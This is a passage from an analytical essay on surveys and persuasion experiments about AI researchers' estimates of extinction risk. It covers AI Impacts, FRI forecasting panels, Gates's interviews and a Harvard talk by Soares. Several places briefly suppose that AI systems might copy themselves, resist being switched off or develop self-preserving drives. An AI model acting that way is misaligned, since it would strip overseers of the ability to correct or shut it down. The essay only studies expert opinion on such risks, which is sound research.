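According to the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published in 2023 at the same six venues as before. About 10% (2,052 people) responded, and the team analysed the answers of 1,580 after removing those it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general extinction question was 10%, double the figure from fourteen months earlier, and the mean was 18.3%.

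Portfolio also reports combined results for the three wordings of the extinction question, which 1,489 people answered. The mean was 18.2%. About 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, and 26% gave at least 25%. The published 2023 figures can be combined in the same way, by weighting each wording according to its number of respondents.

| | October 2023 | December 2024 |
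|---|---|---|
| General extinction question, median | 5% | 10% |
| General extinction question, mean | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Three wordings combined, mean | 16.6% | 18.2% |
| Three wordings combined, answered 10% or more | 47% | 51% |
| Even chance that machines can do every task | 2047 | 2042 |
| Even chance that machines can do every occupation | 2116 | 2098 |
| Want more priority for AI safety research | 70% | 72% |
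| Would be most optimistic if AI progress were "much slower" | 5% | 9% |
| Substantial or extreme concern about false information | 86% | 83% |

The median in the top row suggests a large change in opinion, but every other measure of risk or concern in the table moved by a few percentage points at most.

### Why the median doubled

Most of the jump in the median from 5% to 10% comes from people's habit of answering in round numbers. In 2023, 47% of those who got the general extinction question answered 10% or more, just short of the half needed for a median of 10%. In 2024 the median was 10%, so at least half must have answered 10% or more. That share therefore rose by at least about three points on the same question, which fits the rise of about four points for the three wordings combined. If about half of the 1,489 people got the general question, as in 2023, a four-point rise amounts to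 around 30 people.

For every hundred researchers who would have answered below 10% in 2023, there was a net increase of about eight researchers at or above 10% by the end of 2024. This is a noticeable change, but not a doubling of concern.

The tendency to answer in round numbers doesn't explain the 2.1-point rise in the mean. If four people in every hundred had gone from 5% to 10%, the mean would have risen by only 0.2 points. Those four would have had to go from 5% to nearly 60% to produce the whole rise. More probably, some people already above 10% also gave higher answers than similar people had the year before.

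Chance alone could explain the change in the median. If opinion had not changed, there was roughly a one in ten chance that the 2024 sample would have had a median of 10% or more, because the 2023 figure was already so close to that threshold. Chance is less likely to explain the changes in the combined answers. The rise from 47% to 51% is between two and three times its standard error, and the rise of 1.6 points in the combined mean is about twice its standard error. The people who answered in 2024 probably came from a slightly more worried group than those who answered in 2023.

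The rise could still reflect a change in who answered rather than a change in anyone's opinion, because the response rate fell from 15% to 10%. Suppose that opinion in the field stayed the same, and that five of every fifteen people who would have answered in 2023 ignored the invitation in 2024. If only 39% of those five would have answered 10% or more, the share giving that answer would rise from 47% among the original fifteen to 51% among the remaining ten. A difference of that size is quite possible if people who don't take the subject seriously are the first to stop answering surveys about it. The switch from two venues to six doesn't explain the rise, since it happened in 2023, and Grace and colleagues found that it had no notable effect on opinion.

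If worried people had been more likely to respond in 2024, however, respondents would probably have been more concerned about other risks too, and they weren't. Concern about AI being used to manipulate public opinion fell from 79% to 77%. Concern about dangerous groups making powerful tools, authoritarian rulers controlling their populations, and worsening inequality went from 71–73% to 69–72%. It is possible that only people who specifically feared extinction became more likely to respond, but that is a less natural explanation.

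Critics had already said that the survey attracted unrepresentative respondents. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the 2023 results may have been biased towards an alarmist perspective. If so, a bias of the same size in both years would make both means too high but would not create a difference between them.

The article also describes the headlines of January 2024, which all reported in some form that researchers believed there was a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Some of the people who answered in December 2024 must have seen them. If they had repeated that number, answers would have clustered even more at 5%, and the median would have been less likely to move. AI Impacts' publicity for its own results is therefore a poor explanation of the change.

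New AI systems are a better explanation. Companies kept releasing more capable models in 2024, and researchers again brought forward the date at which they expected machines to do every task. But estimates of extinction didn't simply rise as that date came closer. They hardly changed between 2022 and 2023, when the date moved forward by thirteen years, then rose between 2023 and 2024, when it moved by only five. Perhaps people adjust their forecasts of technology quickly and take longer to think through the consequences. Or the estimates of extinction may also have risen a little by October 2023, and the 149 answers from 2022 were too few to show it.

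### Whether the warnings worked slowly

The warnings of 2023 could also be part of the explanation, if they needed more than five months to take effect. A researcher who reads that Hinton has left Google may change their estimate only a few months later, after looking up his argument or hearing it from a colleague who did. In the model of repeated averaging, a person's influence keeps growing for several rounds of conversation after they have spoken.

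The effect could also come through new researchers. People who entered the field in 2023 first heard of extinction from AI as something Turing Award winners believed, while many of their older colleagues first heard of it as science fiction. The average could then rise as newcomers replaced people who left, even if nobody changed their mind. This would require a large gap between the two groups. If newcomers made up a quarter of the 2024 respondents and accounted for the whole rise, about 64% of them would have had to answer 10% or more, compared with 47% of the rest. The 2023 survey showed no sign of such a gap. Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on the probability people gave to an extremely bad outcome.

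The survey answers about the speed of AI progress are weak evidence of delayed influence. The pause letter had asked for a temporary halt, and the share of researchers who would be most optimistic about the future if progress were "much slower" rose from 5% in 2023 to 9% in 2024. But the share who preferred any slowdown stayed at about a third, so the change was mostly among people who already preferred one.

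Public debate in 2024 did not obviously help the pessimists. A September 2026 Bloomberg article, carried in Greek by Insider.gr, recalled that for most of the previous two years the "doomers" had seemed to be losing the argument, while attention went to the economic promise and risks of AI. If researchers had been following the public mood, their estimates should have fallen by December 2024. Instead, they rose slightly. The rise is equally compatible with arguments from 2023 spreading quietly among specialists and with researchers drawing their own conclusions from the systems they worked with.

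The delay also makes it harder to attribute any increase in worry to Hinton, Bengio or anyone else. By December 2024, nineteen months had passed since Hinton's departure, and he had kept giving interviews throughout. That October he won the Nobel Prize in Physics, which gave him a new audience two months before the survey. If Hinton had made some respondents more worried, nobody could tell from their answers whether the cause was his resignation, an interview a year later or the prize. The influence of the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety is even harder to separate from his and Bengio's, because the organisations' documents were newsworthy in large part for the scientists' names.

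The evidence from October 2023 better fits the view that the warnings did not change the typical researcher's opinion. Researchers could revise their opinions quickly, as they had by then moved their forecasts for powerful AI more than a decade earlier. Yet their estimates did not rise detectably on either extinction question, and they fell on the "extremely bad" question. If the warnings had already had a large effect, something else must have lowered researchers' estimates by a similar amount at the same time. Familiarity with ChatGPT and its mistakes might have done so, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

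The warnings plausibly had a small effect by the end of 2024. If they caused the entire rise between the two surveys, they added about two points to the mean, and two famous scientists, two organisations and everybody who repeated their arguments share the credit for that. Their contribution could be larger if estimates would otherwise have fallen, or zero if new models caused the whole rise. The surveys may also have missed some of the people most affected. According to Portfolio, the team behind the 2024 survey thinks its sample contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the venues the survey draws on. A warning that persuaded many people inside OpenAI or Google DeepMind might hardly have changed the results.

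Even a real effect of one point on the mean would be hard to detect with surveys of this kind. If answers varied as much as they did in 2023 and different people responded each time, each wave would need about 4,200 answers to the same question for a one-point change to be twice its standard error. AI Impacts has never had that many respondents in total.

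## Experiments in persuading forecasters and audiences, 2022 to 2026

Surveys such as those by AI Impacts mostly question different people each time, so they can't show whether a particular argument changed anyone's mind. Several researchers have tested this more directly by presenting people with arguments about AI risk and then checking whether their estimates or beliefs had changed.

### The persuasion tournament of 2022

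The largest attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, organised by the team of psychologist Philip Tetlock. He is known for his work on superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions. In their call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers asked applicants about their views on existential risk. They planned to team superforecasters with specialists in subjects such as AI, biosecurity, climate and nuclear war. Between June and October 2022, 169 people took part, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

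In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, one of the organisers, said that people who debate policy on these dangers already rely on forecasts but rarely state them. He wanted to make those forecasts explicit. Participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. They could win money for accuracy, and the organisers also rewarded explanations that improved other people's forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was for the specialists to contribute knowledge and the superforecasters skill at prediction, and for the two groups to converge.

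Superforecasters and AI experts disagreed about how likely AI was to cause human extinction. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance of it happening by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%, about 8 times as high. The experts' median was 37 times as high for 2050 (1.1% against 0.03%) and 200 times as high for 2030 (0.02% against 0.0001%). Members of the same group also disagreed widely. Apart from two outliers, the 29 AI experts' answers for 2100 ranged from about 0.1% to near certainty.

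Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, because a wrong forecast about the distant future won't embarrass anyone soon. The result would be puzzling, they write, if participants had been weighing the evidence methodically. They also note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried other participants were.

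Extreme long-range forecasts alone don't show bias. Anyone who expects the danger to begin with superhuman AI, and thinks superhuman AI is decades away, will give low figures for the next few years and high ones for 2100. Misjudging other people's forecasts is better evidence of bias, because the organisers could compare those guesses with the actual forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) later checked the 38 short-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall, but both groups had underestimated progress in AI. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to the scores that language models achieved on three tests.

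| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The experts had considered these results two to three and a half times as likely as the superforecasters had. This somewhat weakens the case for preferring the superforecasters' 0.38% because of their track record, at least where the forecast depends on how fast AI improves. The results don't test whether very capable AI would kill everyone, which was a large part of the disagreement between the two groups.

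### Eight weeks of argument between the concerned and the sceptical

FRI then assembled a smaller group to find out why people disagreed so much. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which ran in April and May 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other members of the effective altruism community. Both groups spent eight weeks reading background material, making forecasts, and arguing online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

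The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The gap narrowed by a fifth in percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group moved. It narrowed by only 8% in log-odds, a scale on which a rise from 0.10% to 0.12% is about as large as a rise from 20% to 23%. The sceptics' movement accounted for about two-fifths of that 8%.

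Persuasion may not explain even these small changes. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments they heard during the project. The median of 11 people is a single person's answer. People chosen for their extreme opinions also tend to give slightly milder ones when asked again.

The participants' main task was to look for cruxes, which FRI defined as questions, usually resolving by 2030, whose answers would most change people's estimates for 2100. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who generally distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to demonstrations. If nobody had found such abilities by 2030, the concerned participants would be less worried. But FRI calculated that the answer to one of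 the best cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides' estimates on average, or 1.2 points out of 22.7 for the median pair of participants.

Probability theory limits how far the answer to any such question can move a consistent forecaster. Their current estimate must equal the average of the estimates they would hold after a yes and after a no, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. Suppose a sceptic puts the probability of doom at 0.1% and the probability of a yes at 5%. Their estimate after a yes can then be at most 0.1/5, or 2%. For a yes to raise it to 20%, they would have to think a yes at most 0.5% likely. A single finding can therefore convert a consistent sceptic only if that sceptic is almost certain it won't happen. Rosenberg and colleagues make the related point that if one question could be expected to remove most of the disagreement, the two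 sides would already disagree less.

Some popular topics explained little of the gap. The median probability that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were not strong cruxes either.

The groups disagreed much more about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Their general expectations differed too, because the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned participants from the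 many large mammals that died out after humans arrived.

The groups were closer when asked about a longer period and a broader set of outcomes. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance, and the median sceptic 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within a thousand years. So part of the gap between their p(doom) figures came from the 2100 deadline and the narrower event. In the tournament, the ratio between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates had also shrunk as the deadline moved further away.

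Readers of the FRI summary disagreed about what the failure to converge meant. One suggested that the concerned side relies on long theoretical arguments because it predicts something without precedent, while a sceptic can point to history. Another accepted this but replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. This reader thought that if such an argument fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, it is probably not strong enough to be an exception.

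The project also found that, for both groups, one highly informative question was whether their peers would change their estimates of AI risk over time. A respected sceptic who publicly became worried might therefore move other sceptics more than someone from the concerned group making the same arguments.

### Gates's interviews with AI researchers

In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 researchers about the risks of AI for 40 to 60 minutes each. According to *Interviews*, 92 came from a random selection of people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and outside contacts recommended the other five. The invitation offered payment and did not mention AI safety. Few people accepted, and Gates acknowledged that this biased the sample towards friendly people.

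Gates put two arguments to the researchers: that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being switched off. The researchers were split on whether either argument was valid. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

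During the interview, Gates asked some of the researchers whether they had changed their minds about anything, and 24 out of 58 (41%) said yes. That share is probably too high for the whole group, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds. Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers and 82 replied. In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates reports that 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. People who had reported a change of mind at the time were much more likely to report a lasting effect, with a correlation of 0.49.

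This follow-up took place before ChatGPT was released, so the release can't explain the answers. But Gates never asked for a p(doom), and the question in the follow-up email was whether the interview had "a lasting effect on your beliefs", yes or no. A researcher who had become less worried could truthfully answer yes, and so could one who had only learned what alignment meant. Some may also have said yes to be polite to an interviewer they had liked.

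Gates wrote in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* that older, established people have more developed models of the world and resist change more than younger people. The data were little help in predicting who would change their minds. Whether people had already heard of AI safety was almost uncorrelated (−0.06) with whether they reported changing their minds during the interview. Gates thought newcomers to the subject might be more likely to report lasting effects, but found it hard to tell.

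### A book event at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the most direct measurement of one speaker's effect on p(doom), from an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches in Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for about 35 minutes. Kestin raised objections he had gathered beforehand, for example that language models may be better able to understand human values because they learn from human data. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

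About 180 people attended. Of these, 129 answered an anonymous survey beforehand and 113 answered it afterwards, and Kestin and Soares matched 89 who answered both times. They used the wording of AI Impacts' general extinction question but told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Respondents chose one of seven ranges: under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% or above 95%. Kestin and Soares calculated averages by treating each answer as the midpoint of its range.

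The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered theirs and 54 gave the same answer. Average confidence in the estimates rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. Agreement with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%.

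In the second survey, people also rated how much they had heard or read about the arguments before that day. The table omits the one person who had heard nothing.

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Same | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
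| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

None of the ten self-described experts moved up and two moved down. Kestin and Soares call the evidence for a downward trend among experts weak. The experts may not differ from the people who had heard a great deal. If each expert had that group's 22% chance of moving up, there would be about a one in twelve chance that none of the ten did.

People answered both surveys at the same event, so a new model release or a change in public mood is very unlikely to explain the rise. Random inconsistency doesn't explain it either, because it would have moved about as many people down as up. But people may have felt pressure to give a higher answer after an hour with a speaker who plainly wanted one. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this and note that anonymity can reduce this pressure but not eliminate it.

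The Harvard event had no comparison group that heard a different talk, so nobody can say how much of the 6.4-point rise came from the arguments. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, a small poll of the American public, shows why such a group is useful. Each participant gave a p(doom) before and after reading one of eleven short arguments. Twenty per cent raised their estimate and 15% lowered it, and for the real arguments the average rose by about 1.3 points. One of the eleven was a dummy, only a claim that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It was among the three least effective at raising estimates but among the three that readers found most compelling, and its overall results looked much like those of the real arguments. Estimates at Harvard moved far more in one direction than those in the poll, so the event probably did more than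 prompt people to answer differently the second time.

The size of the rise is also uncertain. A change from 39% to 41% would count as a rise from 30% to 50%, while a change from 41% to 59% would count as no change. Forty people answered only the first survey, and they may have left early or lost interest because the talk didn't persuade them. If all 40 had repeated their first answer, the average rise among everyone who answered the first survey would have been about 4.4 points.

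People's ratings of their own familiarity may also be unreliable, because they gave the ratings after the event. Someone surprised by the talk might decide that they had known only a little before it, which would make newcomers look more persuadable than they were. Soares was the speaker and a co-author of both the book and the study, so he had a stake in the result. He and Kestin did not survey the audience again, so the study does not show how long the higher estimates lasted.

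The audience had chosen to attend an event about a book with an alarming title. Their mean estimate started at 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers who answered the general extinction question in 2023, and only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers. Even if AI researchers responded just as strongly, a single talk would barely change their aggregate estimate. AI Impacts contacts about 20,000 people, and a speaker would have to raise the estimates of more than 3,000 of them by a lasting 6.4 points to raise the group's mean by one point. That would take about 17 audiences the size of Harvard's, made up entirely of researchers AI Impacts might survey.

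### Why people with settled views move less

At Harvard, people who knew little about the subject changed their views more than people who knew a lot, and FRI's forecasters hardly changed theirs in months of argument. But the forecasters also heard both sides at length, while the Harvard audience spent about an hour with one author and a moderator. Gates found no clear difference between newcomers and others. The evidence that newcomers are easier to persuade therefore comes mainly from 89 people on one evening, although one would expect the same of anyone learning about a new subject.

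Experts might not change their minds because they are stubborn, because they have already heard the arguments, or because the arguments are weak. If they had already taken an argument into account, they would be right not to change their minds on hearing it again, since the same evidence shouldn't count twice. This could easily explain the Harvard experts' answers, because someone who has read a great deal about AI risk is unlikely to learn much from a 13-minute summary.

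Many people who work in AI haven't heard the arguments in detail, though. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics. Sixty-three per cent knew nothing, beyond perhaps the name, about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. But people can accept the idea without knowing the term, and 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

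Field also gave each participant one of four texts at random. Three were warnings about AI or other technologies, and one was a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the texts had similar effects. If other experts had failed to move only because they already knew the arguments, Field's participants, who knew them less well, should have been easier to persuade. But only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 per text, so Field could have missed a modest effect.

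The Harvard results also cast doubt on the idea that experts have simply absorbed the arguments. If a talk like Soares's raises newcomers' estimates by 12 points and the effect lasts, people who have heard such talks before should arrive with higher estimates than newcomers. Kestin and Soares found no significant relationship between familiarity and people's estimates before the event. Perhaps the effect fades, or people later hear counterarguments that cancel it out. Newcomers may also come to such an event only if they are already unusually worried, which would hide a real difference between newcomers and well-informed people in general.

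Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for confirming evidence, which is some evidence of stubbornness, but on both sides. FRI's sceptics could also summarise the concerned participants' arguments accurately, and they named findings that would change their minds. People who argue about AI are not obviously more stubborn than other scholars. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes a survey of researchers who had worked on joint projects with their scientific opponents. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave more complicated answers.

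It is harder to tell whether the arguments are weak, because a bad argument can persuade newcomers who don't know the reply. In the first round of the AI Impacts poll, participants saw counterarguments listed beneath each argument. Twenty-one lowered their p(doom), seven raised it and 12 left it unchanged. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates went up on average. A newcomer's estimate therefore seems to depend heavily on which side supplies the reading material.

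The least effective argument in the main round of that poll was an appeal to expert opinion, in which participants read that experts give extinction a substantial probability, "e.g. 5%". The median p(doom) in the poll was 11%, so one reader suggested that some participants had lowered their answers towards the experts' figure. If so, campaigners who cite the AI Impacts median to alarm the public may sometimes reassure people whose own estimates are higher.

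These studies fit best with the view that most well-informed people have already taken the main arguments into account and disagree about how much weight to give them. The studies can't show which side weighs them correctly, and they give little reason to think experts are unusually stubborn.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A better experiment would start by testing what several hundred AI researchers know about the arguments, instead of asking them to rate themselves after a talk. The organisers would then randomly assign them to four groups. One would hear the standard case for AI risk, the second would hear that case and the best replies to it, the third would see evidence that nobody outside the project had seen, and the fourth would hear an unrelated talk. If answers varied as much as they did in 2023, and each person's two answers correlated at 0.7, about 120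 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as Harvard's.

If well-informed researchers ignored the standard case but responded to the new evidence, they had probably already taken the familiar arguments into account. If newcomers raised their estimates after hearing the standard case alone, but not after hearing it with the replies, its effect on them depended on the speaker leaving out the replies. The organisers would need to ask for both independent impressions and all-things-considered estimates, and to repeat the questions after about six months, as Gates did, to see whether any change lasted.

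To test for stubbornness, the organisers would have to ask people in advance how they would respond to a particular finding. A researcher might say that a certain result would raise their estimate from 5% to 15%. If that result came in and they stayed at 5% without being able to name anything that had offset it, they would be stubborn by their own standard. FRI's participants have already estimated how much various events by 2030 would change their minds. If FRI can still reach them in 2030, it can compare those predictions with their actual beliefs.

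## Newer surveys of 2025 and 2026: who is asked and how

Persuasion experiments moved well-informed people's estimates by a few points at most. Survey organisers can get much bigger differences by changing whom they ask or how they ask. In two surveys from the first half of 2026, the median answers to questions about a catastrophe this century ranged from 2% to 25%. In another survey, only about 3% of researchers mentioned existential risk when asked what worried them most about AI.

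### Fifty-nine leaders in AI safety

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for people who lead work on threats to humanity's survival, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

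Both figures are far above those from the AI Impacts survey of December 2024 (median 10%, mean 18.3%), but the questions were different. The summit's question had a deadline, which should lower the answers. It also didn't mention AI, so respondents had to include other causes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, and that should raise the answers. Respondents also interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought wouldn't necessarily make the future bad. Another wouldn't count a future without present-day humans as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it.

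The choice of respondents probably matters more than the wording. Few people become leaders in this field unless they already think the risk is high, and the organisers warned readers about this. Critics said the guest list was narrow even for the safety community, and one guessed that it covered about 30% of thinking on the subject. Another named groups outside the summit's main circle, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and academic machine learning researchers. The average would probably have been higher with more guests from MIRI and lower with more academics.

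The first critic also complained that the organisers had polled attendees after giving them essays by prominent members of the same circle. The organiser who replied thought many people had probably answered before reading the essays. If they hadn't, the 59 answers contain fewer than 59 independent impressions. In a group this small, one respondent moving from 5% to 95% would also have raised the mean by 1.5 points.

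### A forecasting panel and two possible futures

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked them how likely it was that a catastrophe involving AI would kill over a tenth of humanity within a span of five years. FRI asked for separate estimates for a world where AI progresses slowly until 2030 and one where it progresses rapidly. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (FRI, 2026) gives the experts' median estimates.

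| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 10% in the bottom row equals AI Impacts' latest median, but the two surveys asked about different outcomes. FRI counts a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, even if the survivors recover. It leaves out a permanent loss of human power that kills nobody, which AI Impacts counts. Someone could therefore consistently give either question the higher probability.

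FRI's 10% also applies only if progress is rapid. Turning it into an overall probability would require the experts' probabilities for each scenario, including a moderate one between the two:

P(catastrophe) = P(slow) × 2% + P(moderate) × m + P(rapid) × 10%,

where m is the probability of catastrophe if progress is moderate. In a 2025 round, FRI reported that the average expert gave a 28% chance of slow progress and a 23% chance of rapid progress. If m is somewhere between 2% and 10%, the overall figure is between about 4% and 8%.

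That calculation is only a rough guide, partly because FRI asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best description of AI progress, not how probable each scenario was. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, a 2025 forum post, explained why the two are different. Someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario answers 30%, and so does someone who is 99% sure. FRI later corrected its description of the results.

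The post originally objected that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a working day. Someone who expects AI to stall has no closer option, and may be swayed by seeing this much progress described as slow. One of the FRI report's authors replied that panellists only had to choose the best match, and that some of them thought the slow scenario had already happened.

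### How bad a catastrophe has to be

The median expert on FRI's panel also gave a 62% chance of a much smaller disaster by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. The difference comes mostly from the size of the disaster, since the same panel answered both questions with the same deadline.

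*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a similarly low threshold for catastrophe and produced some of the year's more alarming numbers. It reports what 272 experts thought in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's answers and reasons. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on a civilisational scale, such as a global collapse of democracy.

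The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance, on average, of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments took no additional measures against AI risks. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, and it fell to 12% with practical, affordable countermeasures. These are not estimates of p(doom), because a catastrophe could be a financial loss of $100 billion, which would leave humanity's future intact. The 24 figures also cannot be added up, because one disaster could fall under several headings.

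Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasting tournament participants gave only a 0.01–0.35% chance of a catastrophe by 2030, but those participants were asked about some 800 million deaths. FRI's question about smaller disasters is a closer comparison. The median expert in FRI's panel gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050 and, if one happened, a 25% chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16%, which is similar to the Delphi panel's figures for the most serious risks. The two panels may therefore agree more than their headline results suggest.

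### Whether knowledge makes people worry

Severin Field surveyed 111 experts in 2025, mainly to learn why experts disagree. Field found no clear effect from giving them a text about AI. Field emailed 1,090 people and estimated that about 10% responded. Most of them had published at NeurIPS, but the list also included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and researchers from the AI safety fellowship in Cambridge that supported the study.

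Participants rated how well they knew some of the main ideas in AI safety research. Forty-seven per cent said they knew the alignment problem well or fairly well, compared with 21% for instrumental convergence and 23% for scalable oversight (methods of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors). Field measured concern by asking participants whether they agreed with various statements, and did not report their p(doom). Forty-three per cent agreed that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks of AI, but 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them.

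People who knew AI safety concepts were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought that humans could always switch off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 41% of the others. Those who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that people overstate the risks. The correlation was −0.23, so differences in knowledge statistically account for about 5% of the variation in answers.

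Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety comes more from not knowing the research than from rejecting its premises. If so, an organisation could raise the community's estimate by teaching AI researchers about safety research. But the correlation would look the same if people first became worried and then read about safety. A belief that human-level AI is close could also cause both, since it gives people a reason to worry and to read.

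Field's sample shows how much the second explanation might account for. It included a few AI safety workers, who presumably knew the ideas well and had chosen the job because they were worried. All the published averages for this group are whole multiples of one-seventh, so it probably had seven members. They averaged 1.57 on a five-point scale of agreement that people overstate the risks, while everyone else averaged about 3.3. If the group's average self-rated knowledge of instrumental convergence were 3.5 out of 4 and everyone else's were 1.2, these seven people alone would produce a correlation of about −0.19, even if knowledge and concern were unrelated among the others.

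The persuasion experiments also suggest that learning the arguments doesn't reliably produce a high estimate. FRI's sceptics barely changed their estimates in eight weeks of discussion, and the better-informed people at Harvard did not start with significantly higher ones. Knowledge may have a small effect, but the correlation in Field's data is probably due more to worried people seeking out the research.

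### Asking researchers what worries them

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by University College London researchers, who emailed 99,516 authors of recent AI papers in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which didn't mention extinction or ask for a probability. The team sorted the 3,718 written answers into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer.

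Existential risk accounted for 3.4% of the replies, or about 126 people. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly regard AI as a normal technology and worry about how people will use it.

The 3.4% depends on how the team defined its categories. It counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately. One person in the disempowerment category worried about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable, which is close to what AI Impacts asks about. If no reply fell into more than one of the four categories, they would total 10.4%, and about nine in ten researchers would still have named something else.

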